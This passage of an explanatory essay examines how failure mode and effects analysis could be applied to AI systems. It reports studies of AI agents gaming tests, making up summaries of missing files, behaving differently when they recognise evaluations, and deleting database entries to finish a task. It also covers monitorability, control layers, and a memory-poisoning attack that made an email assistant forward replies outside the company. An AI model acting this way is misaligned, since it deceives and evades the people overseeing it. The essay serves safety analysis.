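The scores are illustrative. For occurrence, the company gives 10 to a failure that happens on half of all tasks and takes off one point each time the rate halves. A score of 8 means one task in eight, and 6 means about one in 32. The first row has a detection score of 7 because the agent has defeated the usual check, which is running the tests.

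The worksheet does what an FMEA is for. It puts the irritating but harmless question at the bottom, even though it is the most frequent failure, and it points to a remedy for the top row. If the company keeps a second set of tests that the agent cannot see, the detection score might drop from 7 to 3 and the risk priority number from 448 to 192. The invented information would then be the most urgent problem. An engineer could act on this order, although splitting the rows differently could change the scores.

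The criticality number can also be calculated, and in one respect this is easier than for a relay. For a relay, C = β · α · λ · t needs both a mode ratio α and a failure rate λ. A test of the coding agent measures the rate of one failure mode directly, which gives the product α · λ without a complete list of modes. Suppose the agent handles t = 1,000 reports a month and makes the tests pass without a real fix in one case out of eight. If reviewers catch four in five of these, β is 0.2, and C = 0.2 × 0.125 × 1,000 = 25 false repairs a month. Only a total for the whole agent would require a complete list of failure modes.

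### Where the occurrence figures could come from

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built a test suite of the sort that could fill the occurrence column. It has eight settings, each with its own rule for what counts as specification gaming.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Programming, easy problems | The model's code passes every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
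| Programming, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Data entry | One of the files to summarise is empty, and the model makes up a summary without reporting the problem |
| Sales | The model reaches its quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | The model leaves out the link for rating its service more often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
| Email assistant | The model hides an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a different kind of assistant |
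| Multiple choice, revealed score | The model picks a wrong answer after learning that it will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | The model picks a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

The programming settings are close to the first row of the worksheet. The researchers had another model make one test subtly wrong in each of 80 easy and 80 hard problems. A model gets three attempts and is told which tests it failed. Since no correct program can pass the altered test, a program that passes every test must contain code that a correct one would not. In the data-entry setting, the checking program only checks that each file has an answer of 200 to 500 characters. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

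All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Averaged over the models, the rates were highest for the easy programming problems, the revealed-score questions and the sales task. Newer models have since replaced these, so a company would have to use the researchers' published code to rerun the suite on the model it uses.

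They also looked for causes by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model from the first with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can check. The second model gamed more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the next smallest was 56%. The average increase was 43% in settings without programming and 301% in those with it. An increase of 301% means about four times as much gaming, which would add two points to the occurrence score in the coding agent's worksheet.

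This is some evidence for the first entry in the cause column, but the models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on the data-entry task to have any chance to cheat. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. The reason doesn't affect the occurrence score, which measures how often the failure happens, but it matters for choosing a remedy. Without access to the developers' training tasks, the researchers could not tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

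Raising a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

The researchers tried two remedies that need no retraining, and these would go in the worksheet's column for existing protection. One was to tell the model what to do if a task was impossible. In the data-entry setting, where the instruction was to skip such a task, this cut the rate to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. (The occurrence score of 6 for invented information assumes that the agent has an instruction of this kind and a rate of about 3%.) The same remedy worked less well for programming. Across the three settings where it applied, it greatly reduced gaming by the models from OpenAI and xAI but left the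 others unchanged or slightly worse.

The other remedy was to forbid the specific trick, for example by telling the model not to write code that recognises individual tests. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. It almost eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect on programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect less benefit in real use, because developers will not know every trick in advance and so cannot forbid them all.

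### Does a measured rate hold for other tasks?

A rate from this suite describes how a model behaved on the suite, and it may not hold for the coding agent, which will work on large programs over many steps. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list long programming tasks among the things they did not cover. In their results, the settings with the most gaming also differed from model to model, which a single rate for "gaming" would hide.

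Sampling error is a smaller worry. If an agent gamed 10 out of 80 problems, the usual 95% interval would run from about 7% to 22%, which is roughly one point either way on the occurrence scale. Moving from short puzzles to real work could change the rate much more, and testing more puzzles would not show by how much.

Defenders of view one reply that hardware engineers face the same difficulty and have rules for it. The Department of Defense prefers data from tests on the same equipment under the same conditions of use, but accepts data from similar items in similar use when there are none. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to take bugs that the company has already fixed, plant a wrong test in each, and see what the agent does. Pan and colleagues add that a failure rate is specific to a version of the measurement as well as to the model. They would retest the affected parts whenever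 the model, its instructions or its tools change. After release, they would keep counting failures and compare the count with a record of how much work the agent has done.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) is the only one of these sources to make a direct comparison between OpenAI's safety evaluations and comparable decisions in production. The tasks were long, and in each the agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the evaluations than in production. A worksheet based on those evaluations would therefore have overstated the failure rates. That is safer than understating them, but the rows could still be in the wrong order.

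The reply is good enough for a company that has its own bug records and can repeat the test. It is weaker for a developer who sells a general-purpose agent and does not know what customers will ask it to do. "Similar use" is fairly clear for a relay, where it means similar voltage, load and temperature, but there is no agreed list of conditions that make two programming tasks similar for an agent.

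### What happens to the detection score when models recognise tests?

The detection score depends on somebody noticing the failure. For AI agents, the monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

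A model that recognises a test can also distort the occurrence score. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, since it took a couple of days. If the result holds, the added line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate by about two points on the coding agent's occurrence scale.

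In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, by contrast, an agent's performance did not change significantly when they told it only that it was in an evaluation. When they told it what the evaluation was testing, performance shifted substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The two results may be compatible, because the line about measuring behaviour gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the purpose of the test.

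Developers do not yet publish enough to settle how much this matters. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. An analyst therefore could not use the 43% to correct a score. Counting how often a model mentions the test is no substitute. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few such mentions in their suite, but warned that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

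Defenders answer that the scores should come from ordinary work as well as from tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of its models, starting with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by reviews by other models, automated investigations and a human response. OpenAI checks the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for anything it missed. The share of known failures that such a system catches is close to what the detection column records. OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between evaluations and real use.

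This answer is only partial. Incidents are recorded only if somebody notices them, so a monitor may do well on past incidents and still miss kinds of failure that nobody has noticed. The properties that AISI found to be weakening also matter to deployed monitors, which read the same actions and reasoning.

In such cases, defenders of this view can assume the worst. A company that no longer trusts its monitor can enter 10 for detection, which would raise the score in the first row of the worksheet from 448 to 640. For failures that nobody can detect, the Department of Defense also requires the analyst to consider what a second failure would do in combination with the hidden one. For the coding agent, the second failure might be a release system that installs any program whose tests pass. The company can still check the finished program with tests that the agent never saw. Although an agent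 may behave differently when it recognises a test, the code it has already handed over usually behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

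## View two: attach the entries to training steps and to the parts around the model

The coding agent's hidden tests and the company's release system are outside the network, and an engineer can list them like any other parts. View two builds the whole worksheet from items like these. A trained network may have no usable parts, but its training has steps, and the product built on it has components such as filters, memory and tools. Each step or component has a stated job, so the analyst can ask how it might fail at that job. A catalogue entry goes in the row for the step or component where the problem starts, next to the name of someone who can fix it.

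### Steps as items

In a process FMEA, the items are the steps in making a product. Suppose the factory that makes the relay for the heated tank rivets each contact to its arm. The failure mode is a crooked contact, and the cause is a worn punch. A crooked contact touches its partner over a small area, so it overheats and may weld shut. Welded contacts already appear in the relay's own worksheet as a cause of "fails to open". The process FMEA links that cause to a manufacturing step the factory can change, for example by replacing the punch more often.

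Defenders of view two want the same for AI. They take the behaviour in view one's worksheet and look for its cause in a particular step of training. The method can be used outside factories, since SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) applies to any product, process or software.

In *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply process FMEA to the development of a machine-learning model instead of to the finished model. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. They complain that safety standards call for a systematic analysis of machine learning but don't explain how to do one. Their central idea, which they explained in Torc's public presentation *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), is that the model is the output of a process, so a good process will give a good model.

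Schmitt and colleagues divide the process into 11 steps. Developers request data, collect it, ingest it (bring it together in one place), validate it and preprocess it. They then train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it on new data and analyse feedback from its use. The paper describes 37 potential failures across these steps and pairs nearly all of them with a known remedy.

The accompanying template is a process FMEA worksheet with four columns already filled in: the step, the failure mode, the causes, and the current best practice or control. The team adds the scores, the effect on the larger system, and an owner for each action.

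### One step of the template

The fifth step, "Preprocess Data", turns raw data into a form a training program can use. It has three example rows, each starting from a guide word, which is a prompt to help the team think of failures.

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias | Standardise the data-cleaning procedures |
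| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect normalisation or scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering, which can make the model perform below its best | Document the transformations |

Suppose the model predicts a lorry's stopping distance from records of past braking. An example of the first row is a program that enters zero for missing road temperatures, so the model learns from those records as though the roads had been icy. Normalisation, in the second row, means scaling quantities with different units to a comparable range. If a developer scales speeds in miles per hour as though they were in kilometres per hour, the model learns the wrong relationship between speed and distance. Feature engineering, in the third row, means calculating more useful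 inputs from the raw ones, such as the slope of the road from two height readings.

A team could then score the row for missing values. The severity score comes from the analysis of the whole vehicle, where a wrong stopping distance might rate 9. With illustrative scores of 4 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the risk priority number is 216. If a standard rule for missing values cut occurrence to 2, the number would fall to 108. The data engineers would be responsible for that change.

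All three rows have the same failure mode, which is a failure of the step, although the column heading refers to a failure mode of the model. The items in the cause column appear as "potential failures" in the paper's main text, and the paper's key to the template matches that column to the effects column of an ordinary process FMEA. Some of the controls also don't fully address the mistakes they are listed for. Automating feature engineering would not necessarily catch a wrong unit, and documentation helps people trace a mistake but doesn't prevent it. A team would have to edit these entries before relying on them, and Schmitt and colleagues have made the template open source so that others can edit it.

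The method is more persuasive as a way of finding the right remedy. The presenters at Torc's event described analyses in which the stated remedy for a perception failure is just to improve the training data. The data may be adequate, but the people who labelled it may have made the same mistake throughout. A worksheet with a row for each step gives the team a reason to check the labels. The presenters also said a safety case needs evidence about the process behind a model as well as test results. They don't offer the method as a stand-alone tool or a "silver bullet" for failures that nobody has thought of.

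### What changed after the first applications

The 2025 paper was conceptual. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on applications of the process to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot, and adds two steps. Step Zero defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Step 5 constructs the ground truth (the answers treated as correct during training) or the reward signals. Step 5 matters most for alignment, because none of the 37 failures in the 2025 paper concerned a reward.

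They also found that the usual FMEA scoring criteria were ambiguous when applied to machine-learning development, and wrote new ones for severity, occurrence and detection. Occurrence is hard to score because a developer may carry out a training step only a few times for each model. A factory that rivets a million contacts can count the crooked ones, but the developer has no comparable rate to look up. Better criteria can help two teams score the same row more consistently, but they don't provide that rate.

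### Components of an AI agent

An analyst can also list the parts of the finished product as items. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) is more useful here than its 2019 taxonomy because it concerns agents, which have memory, tools and permissions as well as a model. According to the paper, the taxonomy came out of an FMEA of current agent systems and ones the company expected to see in future.

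Bryan, Severi and colleagues did the work for Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. They interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted researchers, security staff and product groups across the company. They then tried to make existing systems fail, examined those systems' code and threat models, and asked researchers about designs still in development. Microsoft presented the result as a first iteration. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) later called that version "largely forward-looking" and added seven categories.

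The first version has 27 failure modes. Bryan and colleagues classify 16 as security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and 11 as safety failures, which typically harm users or society. They call ten of the 27 "novel", meaning unique to agents, and say which kinds of system each is likely to occur in.

| Novel failure mode | What happens | Where it is likely to occur |
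|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | |
| Agent compromise | An attacker takes over an existing agent with new instructions or a different model | Multi-agent systems that give users direct and broad access to the agents |
| Agent injection | An attacker adds a malicious agent | The same systems, if they also accept new agents |
| Agent impersonation | A malicious agent passes for an existing one | Multi-agent systems |
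| Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker tampers with the way the system creates new agents | Multi-agent systems that can create new agents |
| Agent flow manipulation | An attacker stops, redirects or reorders the work | Multi-agent systems that are distributed or have a changeable order of work |
| Multi-agent jailbreak | Exchanges between agents produce a prompt that defeats the safeguards | Multi-agent systems |
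| **Safety** | | |
| Harmful content between agents | A user reads an agent's unfiltered message to another agent | Systems that show raw output for transparency |
| Unfair allocation | The agent favours some users over others | Systems that balance competing priorities without explicit rules |
| Loss of organisational knowledge | An organisation forgets how to do the work it has delegated | Systems that give agents significant autonomy |
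| Objective placed above safety | The agent pursues its task at the expense of people or other systems | Highly autonomous systems that can change their surroundings |

The other 17 are "existing" failure modes, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The ten security failures are memory poisoning and theft, poisoning of a knowledge base, instructions hidden in outside data, bypassing of human approval, compromised functions, incorrect permissions, resource exhaustion, insufficient isolation, excessive agency, and loss of data provenance. The seven safety failures are insufficient transparency, parasocial relationships, amplified bias, impersonation of users, consent without enough understanding, hallucinations, and misinterpreted instructions. For some of these, such as memory poisoning, Bryan and colleagues explain why agents increase the risk but don't say where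 the failure occurs.

The locations in the table are kinds of system, so an analyst who needs an item still has to decide which component of that system has failed. The names of the existing failure modes are often more helpful because many identify a component, such as the memory, the knowledge base, the approval step, or the permissions. Hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions don't identify a component, so they go in the row for the model.

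An experiment with an email assistant shows what a row for the memory can add. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could decide for itself what to remember. Bryan and colleagues sent it one email asking it to forward its future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The attack worked on four of ten later emails about code, and failed when the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the researchers added an instruction to check the memory before every reply, the attack worked more than 80% of the time. This apparently sensible instruction doubled the failure rate, although the assistant still used the same kind of model. The researchers also propose remedies that change the memory, such as requiring outside approval before the assistant can store anything.

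The taxonomy covers alignment in much less detail. It lists "agent misalignment" as one of eight effects, not as a failure mode, and defines it as an agent pursuing a purpose that its user or creator does not want. The definition allows for non-malicious causes such as flawed data, yet among the ten novel failure modes, only the six attacks have misalignment as a possible effect. Misalignment is not listed as an effect of "objective placed above safety", even though the example for that failure mode would suit a list of specification-gaming cases. In the example, an agent has to add new entries to a nearly full database and deletes all the old ones to make room.

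Bryan and colleagues also leave out the failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless acting as an agent adds something new to them. That boundary is reasonable for a study of agents, but an analyst who used only this taxonomy would have detailed rows for the memory and the tools and few for the model, which determines how the agent uses them.

### Text-to-image models: FMEA and STPA on the same product

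In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both kinds of item on systems that generate images from text. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then applied FMEA and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions instead of failed parts, to three stages.

| Stage | Items in the FMEA | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
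|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Six filtering steps | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | Three functions: filter the prompt, generate 16 images, filter the images | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | Three steps: enter a prompt, generate images, select images | 11 | 9 |

The FMEA was good at finding ways for a filter to go wrong. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The finished system could not then draw what those words describe, which could shut out artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this failure discussed before.

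STPA identified the same problem, but it also covered the people in charge of the filters. One unsafe control action was that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filter. The FMEA had no row for this because its items were the filters, and no filter had malfunctioned. In the combined product, STPA also showed that the product team might never see the image filter's results and might therefore set the model's limits wrongly.

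Each method found 47 problems in total, but this doesn't show that they are equally thorough. The lists were illustrative, and the same person led both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

The study supports view two's choice of items. But like Campean and colleagues, the researchers derived the failure modes from each function, not from a catalogue. For the combined product, they stress that they did not use the literature to find failure modes. They compared their findings with it afterwards.

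They also report that a text-to-image model's architecture is hard to break into components, so their worksheet lists the model as a single item whose function is to generate 16 images per prompt. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) also treats a medical model as a single item. Its example is a simplified clinical process in which a machine-learning model that looks for lesions in a patient's scan is one step among several.

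### Where do reward hacking and goal misgeneralization go?

A fair test of view two is to take one case of reward hacking and one of goal misgeneralization from the catalogues and try to place each in a worksheet row. The reward-hacking case is the automatic repair program that made a sorting program output an empty list. The goal misgeneralization case is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The step for reward signals comes from the 2026 version of the ML FMEA, and the other entries are illustrative.

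| Worksheet column | Repair program | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Construct the reward signal | Collect data |
| Failure mode of the step | The evaluation gives full marks to an unwanted result | The training levels never separate the coin from the far right |
| Cause | The evaluation checks the order of the output and ignores its contents | Nobody requested levels with the coin elsewhere |
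| Effect on the trained system | It passes without sorting anything | It runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin |
| Control | Check that every input item is in the output | Place the coin at random in some levels |
| Owner | The team that writes the evaluation | The team that builds the levels |

Both cases now have an owner and a control, which view one's row for the whole model could not provide as directly. Langosco and colleagues tried the CoinRun control and found that it helped. The repair program's row uses two columns of Krakovna's later spreadsheet. The misspecified goal becomes the failure mode of the reward step, and the behaviour becomes its effect.

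Shah and Krakovna asked their students whether the training data was incorrect, and the same question can help assign further entries. If the feedback rewarded the wrong thing, the entry belongs to the reward step; if the feedback was correct, the analyst should look at what the training situations had in common. Step Zero would help with disputed cases like the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line, because the designers would have to write down beforehand whether they wanted lines or yellow things.

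Goal misgeneralization still fits awkwardly. The same CoinRun failure could go under "Train Model", because running right was apparently easier to learn than finding the coin, or under "Validate Model", because tests with the coin in its usual place would not have exposed it. An ordinary process FMEA can handle a defect with causes in several steps, but the teams would have to agree on who acts.

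A harder problem is that both rows depend on hindsight. Before the experiment, the relevant entry in the ML FMEA would have been "incomplete or insufficient data", with diverse and representative sampling as the control. This is good advice, but it does not distinguish the coin's position from everything else the levels had in common. Training data is always incomplete, so a team could put this entry in every worksheet without learning what its own model will do.

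The comparison with manufacturing is weakest here. An engineer can explain why a crooked contact welds shut and can set a tolerance for the angle, but nobody has a comparable account of how a given set of training levels leads to a given goal. In the "anti-expert" case from Shah and colleagues, the reward was correct and the expert that the agent learned to follow did its job, so a reviewer who checked each training step against its instructions might have passed them all. The ML FMEA also has steps for validation and for feedback from use, much as factories inspect finished products. Those steps test the model as a whole, and the people running them need the list of misbehaviours from view one to know what to look for.

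View two also depends on access. The company that buys the coding agent cannot inspect the developer's reward signals or training data, so it can write rows only for what it controls, such as the agent's permissions, its tests and the release system. These rows can be valuable because some of the controls work whatever the cause of the misbehaviour. If the database agent had no permission to delete entries, it could not delete old ones to make room, whether the fault lay in its reward, its training data or an attacker's instructions. The coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it needs permission to edit the program, and a false repair uses the same permission as a real one.

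## View three: a list of bad behaviours is not a list of failure modes

Defenders of view two had to split the catalogue entry for the automatic repair program between the failure-mode and effect columns to fit it into a process FMEA. Defenders of view three think most entries need to be split like this, because the catalogues never separated failure modes from causes, conditions and effects. They think copying the entries straight into the failure-mode column would be a category mistake, like listing "mosquito bite" and "missed work" as diseases. Several safety engineers have argued for parts of this view, though not all of them would accept all of it.

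### Sorting Microsoft's six unintentional failures

Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy is a fair test because, according to its title, every entry is a failure mode. An analyst could sort its six unintentional failures into the columns of a worksheet as follows.

| Entry | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Failure mode and failure cause together | The definition includes both the unintended behaviour and the faulty reward that explains it |
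| Side effects | Failure effect | The broken vase is a result of the route the robot took |
| Distributional shifts | Operating condition | The lava has moved; the failure is that the agent does not avoid it |
| Natural adversarial examples | Failure mode, with a way of finding it | The model gets an input wrong, and testers went looking for such inputs |
| Common corruption | Operating condition | There is fog in the picture; the failure is the wrong label |
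| Incomplete testing | Gap in the development process | A model that nobody tested properly may still work |

Pai, an engineer who works on aviation safety at NASA's Ames Research Center, noticed the mixture within weeks of publication. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, Pai (2019) observed that many of the entries looked like failure modes of software components, while others were failures of the steps used to develop those components, and so potential causes. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two. This is milder than the verdict in the table, since Pai accepts many of the entries as failure modes.

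The MIT AI Risk Repository has a similar problem. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not separate terminal risks, which are bad in themselves, from instrumental risks, which are bad because of what they lead to. An FMEA worksheet needs that distinction to separate failure modes from end effects.

Putting an entry in the wrong column can distort the scores. Suppose a car's camera misreads one road sign in 50 on the 30 days a year when there is fog, and one in 1,000 on other days. An analyst who enters "fog" as the failure mode may score how often fog occurs, although the camera reads 98% of signs correctly in fog. The row would also leave out the misreadings on days without fog, which are more than a third of the total if the car passes the same number of signs every day. If the failure mode is "misreads a sign", fog becomes one of its causes, just as welded contacts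 are one cause of a relay's failure to open.

A careful analyst can correct this kind of error in a minute, for example by rewriting "common corruption" as "labels the object wrongly". If this were the whole objection, view three would only be advice on how to copy the entries properly.

### Nothing has broken

The more serious objection starts from Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition of an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". When a relay fails to open, an engineer can compare it with its drawing and show that it has departed from its specification. The aircraft-landing program in Krakovna's list got a perfect score by overflowing the simulator's arithmetic, and this result is consistent with the scoring rule because the mistake is in the rule. Engineers doing an FMEA take the specification as given and look for ways an item might depart from it,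 so on this argument they have nothing to enter in the failure-mode column.

Defenders of view one can answer that the designers also intended the program to land the aircraft safely, and it failed to do so. If the analyst writes that function in the worksheet, the overflow is a departure from it. This answer works well for an aircraft, because everyone agrees on what a safe landing is. It works less well for the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line, if the analyst has no record of which one the designers wanted.

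The definition also fits some of the six entries badly. A model that mislabels a foggy picture is wrong even by the standard used in its training, so its outcome is not formally correct. The CoinRun agent also earned little reward once the coin had moved. The argument that nothing has broken is therefore strong for reward hacking and side effects, but weak for recognition errors and goal misgeneralization.

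### Do machine-learning models have failure modes and failure rates?

Engineers had a version of this dispute about ordinary software long before they had it about AI. A relay wears out at an unpredictable moment, so it makes sense to give it a failure rate. Software instead fails because of mistakes that have been there since somebody wrote it, and the same input in the same conditions will trigger the same failure every time. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development for software whose failure would have worse effects.

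The 2019 mailing-list thread began when Peter Bernard Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, circulated Microsoft's taxonomy. Jones (2019) was unimpressed, and replied that learned models are essentially programs, and programs do not always behave as people want. Hunter (2019) thought it was too early to dismiss machine-learning failures as just software or systematic failures. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, which here would be the learning process, the environment and the data. Whether a design change could remove it depends partly on whether the system keeps learning after release. Ladkin (2019) doubted that the link was deterministic, because the calculations involve trillions of rounded numbers and nobody can determine the effect of the rounding.

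By August 2023 the question had come up in two committees that were jointly writing guidance for aviation products with machine learning, one from SAE International and the other from EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation. Pai (2023) reported this to the System Safety Mailing List in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. The topic was already controversial in the committees, and opinion was divided in the same way as it is for conventional software. Pai added that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted both failure modes and failure rates for machine-learning models, which seemed to contradict its position that software has neither. Pai asked for arguments but did not give either side's reasons, and the list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) show no reply under that subject.

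The guidance may not settle the question for the systems in the catalogues. It was still a draft going through ballots and consultations in August 2025, according to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). The first edition covers models that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before use, which leaves out the reinforcement-learning agents on Krakovna's list.

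Other engineers have used the terms anyway. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, apply failure rates and the mean time between failures to AI systems. A machine-learning handbook for the European space industry, ECSS (2024), has a taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes on one page and an example of an FMEA table on the next. These uses show that the terminology is convenient, but a critic would want to know which events the failure rate measures.

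Pai's 2025 paper has an answer. A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same response whenever it gets the same input, so its mistakes are systematic. The inputs, however, arrive in an unpredictable order, and some are more common than others. Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure and defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ_x w(x) · P(x)

where

- P(x) is the probability that the model meets the input x in use;
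- w(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

A model that always gives the same response to the same input can still have a failure rate, because the inputs it receives vary randomly. Working out that rate requires knowing which responses are wrong and how often each input occurs.

Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images in succession, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. Pai requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images. The system overlooks the sign if seven or more of the 12 images are misses, so at that limit the probability is

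P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This comes to about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, which is well within the allowance. The calculation assumes that the images are independent of one another. If glare that hides a sign in one image usually hides it in the next as well, the true figure will be higher.

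In the paper's fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident, Pai puts the network's malfunction beside the random hardware failures and calls this a departure from conventional practice. The malfunction is either a missed sign or a false alarm. Both are valid failure modes, which counts against the claim that a trained model cannot have any. But Pai derived them from the function of the warning system, as Campean and colleagues did for their cruise control, not from a catalogue. The method also needs a correct answer for every input, which is available for a No Entry sign but much harder to get for an agent that writes software.

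### Harm without failure

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that testing is not enough to show that a system is safe. Engineers also have to know how it works, how it fails, and why it has the critical properties they require. They can know this for traditional software, but they do not know exactly how a machine-learning component works, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output. They add that even correctness is hard to specify for general-purpose agents based on language models, and that people fall back on "I know it when I see it".

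A catalogue entry records that a model once did something bad but not what caused it, so an analyst filling in the worksheet cannot tell whether another model will do the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that some harm comes from what a system can do rather than from any failure. A language model that helps with research may tell a malicious user how to make a biological weapon, and the answer is dangerous because it is correct. A developer could cover this case in the worksheet by adding "refuses dangerous requests" to the model's functions, but would first have to think of the danger, which is what the worksheet is supposed to help with.

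Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a weakness in their remedy. If a task needs AI, checking the result will probably need AI too, and the checker will also be a black box. They also call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on particular misbehaviours supports. For example, moving the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels helped without anyone fully understanding the network, but it didn't provide the general account they want.

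An earlier paper, *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020), gives dangerous behaviour its own category, the hazard contribution mode. This is a way in which a component's output can put the wider system into a dangerous state, whether or not the component has failed. Smith and colleagues judge each output against three limits: accuracy bounds for whether it is close enough to the best possible answer, a requirement for whether it is acceptable, and a safety threshold for whether it is dangerous. The component fails only if the output breaks the requirement. An output can be accurate, meet the requirement and still cross the safety threshold.

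They then ask whether the engineers could have expected the output from what they saw when they validated the model. This gives four modes.

| Hazard contribution mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but the marking is an old one that no longer applies |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
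| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, as its reward permits, but the rules of the air require both to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

For a system that learns from rewards, "accurate" means choosing the actions that earn the most reward. The scheme therefore separates the two catalogues of alignment failures quite well. By this measure, the aircraft-landing program's behaviour was unexpected and accurate, although it would have been lethal in a real aircraft. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was unexpected with error. A team that looked only for errors in its FMEA might find the CoinRun problem but would miss the landing one.

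Smith and colleagues intend their hazard contribution modes for use alongside FMEA, and say that some of them are also failure modes. They support the claim that a dangerous behaviour need not be a failure mode, but they do not claim that a learned component has no failure modes. Whether their first example counts as a failure also depends on whether one assesses the component or the whole car. The lane-keeping component measured its distance accurately, but the car failed at its job of staying in its lane.

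### STPA as the alternative

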